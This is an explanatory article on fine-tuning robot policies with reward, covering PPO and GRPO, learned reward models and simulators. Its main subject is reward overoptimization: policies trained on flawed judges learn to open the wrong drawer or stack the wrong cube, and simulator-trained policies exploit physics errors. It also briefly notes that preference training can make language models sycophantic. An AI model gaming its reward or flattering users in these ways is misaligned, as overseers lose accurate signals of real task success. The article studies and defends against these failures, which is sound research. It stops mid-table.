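# Failure modes of robot policies fine-tuned on reward

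## How a robot policy is fine-tuned on reward

A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. For robots that handle objects, the policy is now usually a neural network. Engineers usually begin by training it to imitate demonstrations, most often recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. Increasingly, they add a second stage called reward fine-tuning, which is a form of reinforcement learning. The robot attempts the task many times, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The policy before reward fine-tuning is called the initial policy.

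Fine-tuning on reward usually raises success rates, sometimes by a lot. *πRL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a policy called π0 and raised its average success rate over four simulated benchmarks from 51.1% to 80.3%. But the same training can make a robot move jerkily, press too hard or fail at tasks it could do before, and these problems may not show up in the success rate. If the scoring is unreliable, some of the counted successes may also involve the wrong object.

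### What the policy takes in and puts out

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Engineers build most VLAs on a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. The model outputs movements as tokens, the same way a language model outputs words. It assigns each number in a command, such as how far to move the hand along one axis, to one of 256 bins, and each bin has its own token.

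Other VLAs output continuous numbers. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by the robot company Physical Intelligence. It takes in images from three cameras, the current positions of the joints and grippers, and a prompt such as "make me an espresso". It outputs 50 sets of joint angles and gripper commands for each second of movement. Running a model of that size 50 times a second would be impractical, so it predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes before the model runs again.

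A diffusion policy produces actions by removing noise step by step from random numbers. In *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a network uses the camera images to estimate the noise in a random sequence of actions, then subtracts part of that estimate. Repeating this step (10 times in the real-robot experiments) produces a usable sequence. The robot executes the first part of it, takes new camera images and starts again from fresh noise.

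The random start also lets the policy do the same task in more than one way. In one test, a robot has to push a block and can go round it on the left or the right. Each route is a behavioural mode, a distinct way of doing the task. The diffusion policy used both routes and committed to one within each attempt, whereas two older methods favoured one side and a third failed to commit to either. Many recent VLAs, including π0 and π∗0.6, generate their actions with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, so a policy can be a VLA and also denoise its actions.

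### Why imitation comes first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If the score is 1 for a finished task and 0 for everything else, an arm that moves at random will almost never earn a 1, so the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) reports that with such sparse rewards a standard algorithm often learned nothing useful within a practical number of attempts. *RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) uses a simulator that gives partial credit for progress, because no demonstrations exist for its robot body.

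Even a few demonstrations can speed up reward fine-tuning. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) first trained OpenVLA on 140 demonstrations of a simulated pick-and-place task, and reward fine-tuning then took about half as many steps. Without those demonstrations, the model eventually performed about as well, but both runs started from a model already pretrained on 970,000 demonstrations.

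Imitation alone can improve a robot policy only up to a point. A small deviation from the demonstrated path puts the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, where its next action is a little worse, and the errors compound. When Liu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (further training to copy demonstrated actions), performance levelled off at around 16,000 demonstrations. Reward fine-tuning matched that performance on familiar set-ups and did 42.6% better on unseen objects and tables. All the demonstrations came from a motion planner and all the tests ran in simulation, so the gap may differ with human demonstrations or real arms.

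### One round of training

A round begins with running the policy. *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the model receives an observation and outputs an action chunk, then a simulator executes the chunk and returns the next observation. This repeats until the attempt ends. Hundreds of simulated copies can run in parallel. The policy draws its actions at random from its own distribution, because identical attempts would leave nothing to compare.

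Each execution then receives a reward. In the simplest case, described in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is 1 if the robot completed the instruction and 0 otherwise.

The algorithm then turns rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected in that situation. Actions that lead to success from an easy starting position therefore get a smaller advantage than actions that lead to success from a hard one. Finally, the algorithm updates the network's weights to make actions with positive advantage more probable and actions with negative advantage less probable. The next round runs the updated policy.

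Two algorithms dominate, and both usually rest on the same formula. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximizes the average, over all recorded actions, of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the probability of the action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. If ρ is 1.1, the action has become 10% more likely. The clip term holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, a good action yields no further gain once it is 20% more likely than before, which limits how far one lucky batch can move the policy.

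PPO gets its expectations from a critic, an extra network that predicts the future reward from the current observation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs the same task several times instead of using a critic. It computes each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If only 1 of 8 succeeds, that success gets about 2.65.

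GRPO takes less compute, but its signal is coarse. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero, and Zang and colleagues discard such groups. *PolicyTrim* (2026) points out that learning therefore stalls as the success rate gets high, and that a pass-or-fail reward doesn't favor short executions over long ones. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) notes that scoring only whole executions gives their different stages much the same credit, so a clumsy detour on the way to success gets reinforced along with the grasp.

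It is not quite settled whether PPO or GRPO works better. Liu and colleagues found that PPO consistently outperformed GRPO, which struggled to learn at all. Zang and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, later got GRPO to work well. On simulated pick-and-place, it raised OpenVLA's success rate from 53.9% to 84.4%, compared with 96.1% for PPO. It also brought another model to 98.1% across the 130 tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. Implementation details probably contributed to GRPO's poor early results.

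### Treating denoising as a series of decisions

The formula requires the probability of an action. A VLA that emits tokens provides this directly. A diffusion policy can produce the same action chunk from many random starts and along many denoising paths, so computing the chunk's probability would require summing over all of them, which is intractable.

Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (DPPO), get around this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. Each step starts from the observation and the current noisy chunk, and the decision is the slightly cleaner chunk that follows. That chunk is drawn from a Gaussian (a bell curve) whose centre the network computes, so the chunk's probability given the step's inputs is easy to calculate. The reward is zero at every denoising step except the last, when the robot carries out the chunk.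 An execution of 40 chunks with 10 denoising steps each becomes a sequence of 400 decisions, which PPO can treat like any other sequence.

Ren and colleagues showed that learning over such long sequences is practical, at least for fine-tuning, although earlier researchers had expected it to be too noisy to work. Often it is enough to train only the last few denoising steps and have a frozen copy of the initial policy do the earlier ones. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) still uses the method, to fine-tune a humanoid robot's planner.

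Flow matching complicates this because its path is fully determined after the random start, which leaves no room for exploration. Chen and colleagues add noise during training and remove it afterwards. On one set of tasks, a policy that started at 65.2% success reached 73.1% after 100 training steps with a low noise level and 98.1% with a high one.

Amin and colleagues avoid using probabilities. They train a value function, which serves as the critic, to evaluate every recorded action, and they label each action with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The VLA then learns to produce both kinds of action through ordinary supervised training, and at run time it receives the positive label. On a laundry-folding task, this method clearly outperformed their version of PPO. The comparison used stored data from earlier policies, which PPO is poorly suited to, so it is weak evidence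 about how PPO performs with fresh data.

### Which weights change

Updating all 7 billion parameters takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, the addition is the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096. These have about 262,000 trainable numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The 32 is called the rank, and Liu and colleagues used this value.

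A low rank seems to suit reward fine-tuning, but engineers may be adding the low-rank update to the wrong part of the network. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) compared the weights of several flow-based VLAs before and after reward fine-tuning. The low-rank changes were mostly in a small component that gives the network the current denoising step, which standard LoRA set-ups leave out. Fine-tuning raised average success from 60.8% to 86.3%. Restoring the original weights everywhere except that component still left average success at 80.9%, although one model lost most of its gain.

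The component receives neither the image nor the instruction. Much of these policies' improvement was therefore a general adjustment to how they produce movements, the same for every scene and command. This fits a result from Chen and colleagues, whose fine-tuned policies still performed well in altered surroundings but showed no clear improvement on manipulation tasks they had not been trained on.

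### Where the reward comes from

On real robots a person can judge the result, but they have to watch every attempt. Amin and colleagues had raters label each episode as a success or a failure. They turned the labels into a reward of −1 for every time step, 0 at the end of a success and a large penalty at the end of a failure, so faster successes score higher. The number of tasks completed per hour more than doubled on their hardest laundry and espresso tasks.

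A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so it can compute a ground-truth reward, which is one based on the true state of the task. Liu and colleagues gave the policy a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it.

Outside a simulator no such record exists, and human scoring is slow, so researchers increasingly use a learned reward, which is a model that scores an execution, usually from images and the instruction. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score the policy as it practises inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will see after an action. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other learned rewards that estimate progress through the task and so give feedback before it ends. A learned reward takes little human effort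 and works almost anywhere, but it sometimes scores an execution incorrectly.

The remaining source is preferences. A person or a rule picks the better of two executions, and training makes executions like it more probable. Language models often learn this way. With robots, it is hard to get two attempts from exactly the same starting state. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, a preference method did worse than PPO, but they derived the preferences from a sparse simulator reward, so the result is weak evidence of how well careful human judgements would work.

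### Overoptimization and the pull towards the initial policy

Each of these rewards is a proxy for doing the task the way a person wanted. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the reward while the outcome it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Researchers have measured this divergence in detail for language models, but the mechanism is general. The harder an algorithm searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find behaviour that scores well for the wrong reason.

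The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. Training then maximizes

E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's distribution of behaviour, π, has moved from the initial policy's, π₀. The number β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form:

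π∗(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies how often the initial policy produced an execution x by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.5, the factor for an execution with reward 1 is about 7.4 times the factor for one with reward 0. With β at 0.1, it is about 22,000 times. Behaviour that the initial policy never produced stays at probability zero whatever its reward, but behaviour it rarely produced can become common if β is small. The factor is the same whether the execution earned its reward or the judge gave it by mistake.

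Robot researchers do not always include this term. The work on task-agnostic world models sets it to zero. PPO's clipping is a poor substitute because it limits the distance from the previous round's policy, not the initial one, so many small steps in one direction can add up to a large drift. Amin and colleagues avoid this drift by restarting each round from the pre-trained model. Moving away from the initial policy can also be useful. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, 2025) reports a policy that pushed an object to its goal where the demonstrations had shown it grasping, a shortcut the paper calls "pushcut". This shortcut is a fault only if pushing the object is unacceptable.

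### A carrot on a plate

Suppose the instruction is to put a carrot on a plate. A cucumber lies next to the carrot, and a mug stands between them and the plate. The initial policy passes the mug on the left about as often as on the right and succeeds 60 times in 100. Engineers fine-tune it with GRPO, using a vision-language model as a learned reward to classify the final image as a success or failure. After fine-tuning, the reward model classifies 95 executions in 100 as successful.

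A few of those 95 executions may show the cucumber on the plate. This is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. Each time the judge marked one as successful, the update treated it as a success. The simulator reward of Liu and colleagues would have been zero for these executions.

In other executions, the robot delivers the right vegetable, but its arm shakes on the way. Engineers measure this shaking as jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. The final image doesn't show the shaking, or how hard the gripper squeezed the carrot or pushed it against the plate. That force breaks nothing in a simulator, but it might break something on a real table.

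The engineers then ask the robot to close a drawer, which the initial policy did reliably, but the arm reaches for the plate. This loss of success on tasks the policy could do before it was trained on another is called forgetting. Trials of the carrot task alone could not have revealed it.

After fine-tuning, nearly every execution passes the mug on the left, even though the KL-regularized optimum for an accurate pass-or-fail reward would have kept successful left and right routes in their original proportions. This narrowing of behaviour to one or a few modes is called mode collapse. It does no harm until something, such as a bottle placed to the left of the mug, blocks the route the policy almost always takes.

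## Testing a learned reward before training

A judge that sees only images can mistake a failure for a success if it looks like one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about training robots and game-playing programs on human judgements, describes an early case. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, and the people judging the video clips mistook this for a grasp. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

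*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn a reward from human comparisons. People watch two clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network learns a reward that predicts their choices, and reinforcement learning maximizes that reward while people continue to compare new clips. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the policies sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, the reward model had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips, so the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

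Engineers who fine-tune robot policies often freeze the reward model before training, so its mistakes remain while the policy changes. They therefore need to find those mistakes in advance.

### Failures that score as successes

Vision-language models still make such mistakes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 of them, released up to December 2025, rate 2,831 videos of robot executions from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). A person had checked the correct rating for each video. The most accurate model, RoboReward 8B, which the team had trained for this purpose, was off by 0.67 points on average. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained partly on robot data, was off by 0.91.

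Individual errors can be much larger than the average, which was below one point. In one video, the robot failed to grasp a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, yet the Gemini model gave it a 5. In another, the drawer opened and the model gave it a 2. A third video, which also got a 5, showed a toy monkey hanging in the gripper above the towel it should have been lying on. When the team asked the model to describe the first video, it described fingers closing around the handle and a successful pull, neither of which the video clearly showed.

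Errors like these weaken training. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on a real arm with each of three judges. On the monkey task, success rose from 5% to 75% with a human judge, to 50% with RoboReward 8B and to 10% with the Gemini model. On the drawer task, it rose from 10% to 90% with the human, to 80% with RoboReward 8B and to 45% with the Gemini model. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between 90% and 80% could easily be chance, but the Gemini model was clearly a worse judge than the human.

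A policy can earn more of a learned reward without getting any better at the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used an off-the-shelf vision-language model to detect whether a simulated arm had fitted a nut onto a peg. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

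One way to reduce a judge model's errors is to rewrite its instruction. The method cuts a few demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, so it is known which clips show a finished task. A second model then proposes new wordings, and the procedure keeps those that reduce the errors. On a task of moving a can, the judge at first accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips. With the new wording it accepted none, but it also accepted only 68.8% of the finished ones. This is usually an improvement, because a missed success only weakens the learning signal, while a false one reinforces the wrong behaviour. Policies trained with the new wordings did better in simulation, and on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, they did as well as policies trained with a hand-written reward. Because every clip came from a correct demonstration, the procedure can detect a judge that reports success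 too early, but not one that accepts the wrong object.

A reward model can be useful without being very accurate. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained one to estimate progress in steps of 0.1. It gave exactly the right value 13.9% of the time and came within 0.2 of it about half the time. Fine-tuning on its scores still improved policies in simulation, and using the scores to weight training examples improved policies on four real tasks. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of attempts, but a consistent error in favour of one kind of failure doesn't, because each update pushes the policy towards that failure.

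In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, using the smaller RoboReward model to provide the reward. The model often gave the top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended attempts too early and reinforced the mistake. Success rose from 20% to 55%, but reached 85% with their own reward model, Robometer.

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million executions, including many failures. For each video frame, it predicts how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. It was also trained to pick which of two videos better matched an instruction. In some pairs the videos showed different tasks, and the one that didn't match the instruction was labelled as zero progress. This should have taught the model to give low scores to videos of the wrong task, even when it was done correctly.

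### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer had the same weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned policies on learned rewards, then checked what the robot had actually done using the simulator's records, which the reward models never saw.

In the main task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and fails to open the middle one, the execution counts as a wrong-object failure. The robot uses a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations of this task. Initially, 17.2% of executions were successes, 14.1% were wrong-object failures and 68.7% were other failures, most of which made little progress.

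Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the policy with PPO, treating each denoising step as a decision. Each training run used 5,040 attempts. Robometer received eight frames from each attempt, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. For comparison, other runs used a ground-truth reward, the distance the middle drawer had opened as a fraction of 54 mm. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in outcome comes from the reward. The team tested every policy on the same 512 starting seeds.

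| Reward | Training runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, used as its developers recommend | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased both successes and wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues then added three more runs per reward. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the ground-truth reward. If the choice of reward made no difference, a gap that large would occur in about two of every 10,000 such comparisons.

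The second row of the table uses Robometer's published recipe, which rewards progress at every step and counts the task as finished once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer executions, 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures passed that threshold.

Success rose by 10.0 points over the eight Robometer runs, but about half of that rise came from flawed executions that opened the upper drawer as well as the middle one. With the ground-truth reward, such executions made up about a quarter of the rise.

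The effect also appeared on a real robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet for a Franka Research 3 arm and ran the simulation-trained policies on the arm without further training. They tested the initial policy in 120 trials and three policies per reward in 40 trials each. The initial policy pulled the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies and 10.0% for the ground-truth policies. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the ground-truth reward. The Robometer policies' wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 points above that of the ground-truth policies, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so it is fairly certain that their rate was higher but unclear by how much.

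### Why accuracy and rising success hid the problem

Teams normally test a reward model by checking how well it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC on the initial policy's drawer executions was 0.850, which looks good.

But that figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 352 were other failures, and Robometer told them apart from successes well, with an AUROC of .914. The remaining 72 were wrong-object failures, and there the AUROC was .539, barely better than a coin toss. Weighting each by its share of the failures gives

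0.83 × .914 + 0.17 × .539 ≈ .850

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76. On a second drawer layout, Robometer usually scored wrong-object failures above successes (AUROC .372), but its overall AUROC was .813. In 13 of the 16 executions it scored highest on that layout, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

To find the cause, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions. For "pick up the cup", nearly all scores fell to about .01, so Robometer responds to the kind of task. For "open the top drawer", videos in which the robot opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those in which it opened the top one. Robometer detects that a drawer is opening, but its score depends little on which drawer the instruction names. Its mismatched training pairs came from across a huge dataset,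 so probably few showed the same action on a neighbouring object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found in simulated tests that more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of .83. The two findings are compatible, because Lee and colleagues measured only success, and success rose in the drawer experiment too. Accuracy can help a team choose between reward models, but it is a poor guide to whether the chosen model scores a rare kind of failure too highly.

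The success rate improved steadily during training, so it did not reveal the problem. Most of the initial policy's executions were failures other than wrong-object failures, and training turned some of these into successes and some into wrong-object failures. On the second layout, where Luo and colleagues compared each execution before and after training, 302 of these other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

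### How training changes each outcome's share

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights each of the initial policy's executions by exp(r/β), predicts this pattern. Adding up all executions with the same outcome c gives that outcome's new share:

p(c) = p₀(c) · M(c) / M

Here p₀(c) is the outcome's share before training. M(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial policy's executions with that outcome, and M is the average over all its executions. An outcome's share therefore grows when M(c) exceeds M.

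If β is large, the policy moves only a little, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The formula then becomes

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · (1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward overall) / β)

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they outscore the average execution. This happens easily when most executions accomplish little. Luo and colleagues note that the same condition explains how training on human preferences can make language models more sycophantic.

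On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-object failures and .32 overall, which implies about .18 for other failures. Suppose, to keep things simple, that every execution with the same outcome gets the same score, and let 1/β be 1. The factors exp(r/β) are then 1.90, 1.84 and 1.20. Multiplying them by the initial shares gives

- success: 17.2% × 1.90 = 32.6%
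- wrong object: 14.1% × 1.84 = 25.9%
- other: 68.7% × 1.20 = 82.2%

These add up to 140.8%. Dividing by that total gives about 23% success, 18% wrong-object failures and 58% other failures. The two higher-scoring outcomes now have larger shares, and the third has a smaller one.

Luo and colleagues did the full calculation with the score of every execution, choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. In the eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2. The formula may have underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures because it can only change how often the initial policy's own executions occur, whereas real training also creates new behaviour.

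### When success starts to fall

As the average reward rises during training, an outcome that used to score above the average can end up below it. If wrong-object failures score highest, the average eventually passes the score of a success, and successes become rarer from then on.

The second drawer layout has the right conditions for this. Its initial policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards, produced 23.0% successes, with an average score of .63, and 16.6% wrong-object failures, with an average score of .70. Under the same simplification as before, success would rise to about 45% when 1/β is near 6, then fall back to about 25% by the time 1/β reached 20, when nearly all other executions would open the wrong drawer. The real training runs on this layout stopped well before that point, with success up 8.4 points and wrong-object failures up 3.8.

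Luo and colleagues did see success fall in a more restricted experiment. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a small selector to choose which of 24 fixed noise sequences the policy started from. With GRPO and Robometer's reward, the selector converged on the sequences that scored highest. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A second run ended almost the same way. With the ground-truth reward, the same method reached 54 and 58 successes.

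At this stage, the reward rises while success falls, which is how researchers usually describe overoptimization. It does a lot of damage, but a team that measures true success will notice it. The earlier stage, in which success and wrong-object failures rise together, is easier to miss.

A stronger KL penalty would not solve the problem. On the second layout, wrong-object failures had already increased at the first checkpoint and kept increasing as the policy moved further from its starting point. Keeping the policy closer to that point would have reduced these failures, but also the improvement.

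### A check that needs no training

The formula depends only on the initial policy's executions and their scores, so a team can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation set.
2. Sort the executions into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.
3. Have the reward model score them all.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the executions they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

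In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the check took between 120 and 512 executions, about a tenth or less of a single training run. A simulator can label the executions, and on a real robot a person can label them by watching the videos. Luo and colleagues used the check in nine studies, each of which combined one reward with one initial policy and set-up. It predicted an increase in five studies and none in the other four. All nine predictions were correct, and seven were made before training. The check also gave a warning on the real robot's videos, where wrong-object failures scored .59 on average, compared with .10 for all executions.

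It is hard to decide which executions can replace each other during training. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other execution, so the right comparison is the overall mean score. In the team's second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. Its initial policy mostly chose a cube by position, regardless of colour. If training strengthens the preference for one position, the robot will stack the cube there more often and the other cube less often. Wrong-object stacks and correct stacks therefore replace each other, so the right comparison is the mean score of the correct stacks.

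Robometer gave higher scores when the robot stacked a cube from the second position, whichever cube it was. A nearly red decoy was therefore expected to cause trouble only if it lay in that position.

| Position of the red cube | Decoy | Mean score, wrong / correct stacks | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly red | .67 / .55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
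| Second | Nearly red | .52 / .73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

Each row covers three training runs. In the first arrangement, training with the ground-truth reward eliminated wrong-object stacks, so Robometer's scores caused the increase in them. In the second, training with Robometer raised correct stacks to 88%.

A third arrangement kept the red cube in the first position but alternated between a nearly red decoy and a blue one. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube very low. Because the policy chose between positions in much the same way with either decoy, Luo and colleagues pooled the scores across both decoys and predicted no increase in wrong-object stacks. Those stacks again fell to zero, and success rose to 84%. Treating the decoys separately would have led them to wrongly predict an increase in stacks of the nearly red one.

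The choice of comparison also mattered in the second arrangement. Wrong-object stacks there scored .52 and all executions averaged .34, so the rule for the drawer task would have raised a false alarm. To choose the right comparison, the team had to know how the policy picks a cube, which they learned by swapping the cubes.

The result of the check also depends on how good the initial policy is. Suppose that training can shift probability freely among the executions of the robot that has to put a carrot on a plate, and that they get the same mean scores as on the drawer task. If the robot delivers the carrot 60 times in 100, delivers the cucumber 10 times and fails in some other way 30 times, the overall mean is about .50. The cucumber executions score .61, so training should make them more common. If it already delivers the carrot 90 times and makes each kind of mistake 5 times, the overall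 mean is about .62, and the cucumber executions score just below it. The same reward model could be harmful for one policy and acceptable for another, so a team has to run the check on the policy it plans to train.

### Scoring the scene with the other objects put back

If the check gives a warning, the reward has to change. Subtracting the score an execution gets when the instruction names the wrong drawer made matters worse, because Robometer scored successes even higher under the wrong instruction. Training a separate classifier to recognize success raised success on the second drawer layout by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but the classifier had learned from 384 executions labelled by the simulator.

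Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no labels. After each execution, they restore the recorded simulator state for each of the eight frames and return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position. They then render the frames again and score the new images with Robometer. If the instruction is to open the middle drawer and the robot has pulled out only the upper one, the new images show all the drawers in their starting positions, and the execution gets a low score. If the robot has opened the middle drawer, that drawer stays open in the new images and the score hardly changes.

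On the initial policy's drawer executions, this re-rendered reward lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27. The mean score of successes fell only from .64 to .61. The check therefore predicted that training would not increase wrong-object failures. Over three runs, they rose by only 1.9 points while success rose by 14.1, about the same as with the ground-truth reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused trouble, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained this way pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often.

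Two control experiments show that the benefit comes from putting the objects back. When the team re-rendered the images without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. When they gave zero reward to any execution that moved an unnamed object by more than 1 mm, success on the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. The initial policy had nudged another drawer in nearly all of its successes, so the rule removed the reward for those too.

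The repair works only where the training software stores every object's position and can move objects freely. It cannot be used when training on a real robot or inside a learned world model, where the predicted images may themselves show a success that would not have happened. The repair also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the new images show the glass standing upright, and the policy's reward does not drop. A team that cares about such damage has to measure it separately.

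The evidence is still limited to two tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the real-robot trials cover only the drawer. Each policy had learned a single task from demonstrations and started with a success rate of around 20%. Half of the stacking demonstrations showed the decoy, so wrong-object behaviour was common from the start. A VLA that has seen many objects and instructions may make this mistake less often, which might make the effect smaller. The check also finds only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label. It would count a jerky motion or a hard squeeze as a success if the right drawer ended up open.

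## Training in a simulator or a learned world model

A simulator or world model has to predict the result of each action, and some of its predictions are wrong. The policy can then learn motions that succeed only because of these errors. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it can happen even when the reward is perfectly accurate. A language model fine-tuned on single answers doesn't have this problem, because each action only adds a token to the text, so the result can be computed exactly.

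### Three places to train

On the real robot the physics is always right, but attempts are slow and someone usually has to reset the scene. *A Survey of Robot Manipulation in Contact* (2021) warns that trial and error can also produce dangerously high contact forces. In *ReCal-VLA*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold T-shirts, and each round of 16 attempts took about 70 minutes. At that pace, the 5,040 attempts that Luo and colleagues used for each drawer policy would take about 15 days without a break.

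A physics simulator can run hundreds of attempts in parallel and provides a ground-truth reward. But engineers have to model every object and scene, and soft materials such as cloth are hard to model well.

A world model, unlike a hand-built simulator, learns from recordings. The kind described here takes recent images and the robot's next actions and generates video of what would follow. A learned reward then has to score success from that video. Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter (2026), in *Towards VLA-Dreamer*, argue that a world model of this kind can capture details that hand-built simulators leave out, although they have not yet tested their design.

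### How a simulator handles contact

A simulator advances time in small steps. At each step it checks which bodies overlap and computes forces that push them apart. A peg moving at half a metre per second travels 1 mm in a 2-millisecond step, so it can be 1 mm inside a wall before any force acts on it. Many simulators also treat contact as slightly soft, because perfectly hard contact is difficult to compute.

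Simulators also simplify friction. They usually limit the sideways force to a fixed coefficient times the force pressing the surfaces together. If two fingers each squeeze with 10 newtons and the coefficient is 0.5, they can hold about 1 kg. If the real coefficient is 0.3, the same grip drops anything heavier than about 600 g. Real friction also varies with dust, moisture and wear.

Simulators often replace detailed shapes with simpler ones. In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) built objects from small spheres, using 512 in one test. When they ran 512 or more copies of the scene at once, the contacts exceeded the memory reserved for them, so the simulator dropped some, and training broke down in all three runs.

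Some policies exploit simulators that let solid bodies overlap. *Midas* (2022) describes policies trained to put a peg into a hole in Bullet, a widely used simulator. In many of the tests that counted as successes, the peg visibly overlapped the container. Policies trained in the paper's own simulator, which rules out overlap, had no such cases. According to *IndustReal* (2023), some overlap is unavoidable in simulators that handle this much contact, especially when they run in real time. Its method ignores any training attempt in which bodies overlap by more than 1 mm and weights the reward of the others by the depth of the overlap. This worked best for avoiding overlap and for learning the task.

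### A block that jams on the real robot

Kim and colleagues tested how inaccurate contact simulation affects policies on a real robot. The robot had to fit a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole. All the policies shared the same picking and aligning stages, so only the insertion differed.

| Simulated contact shapes | Reward | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hand-written | 6 of 20 |
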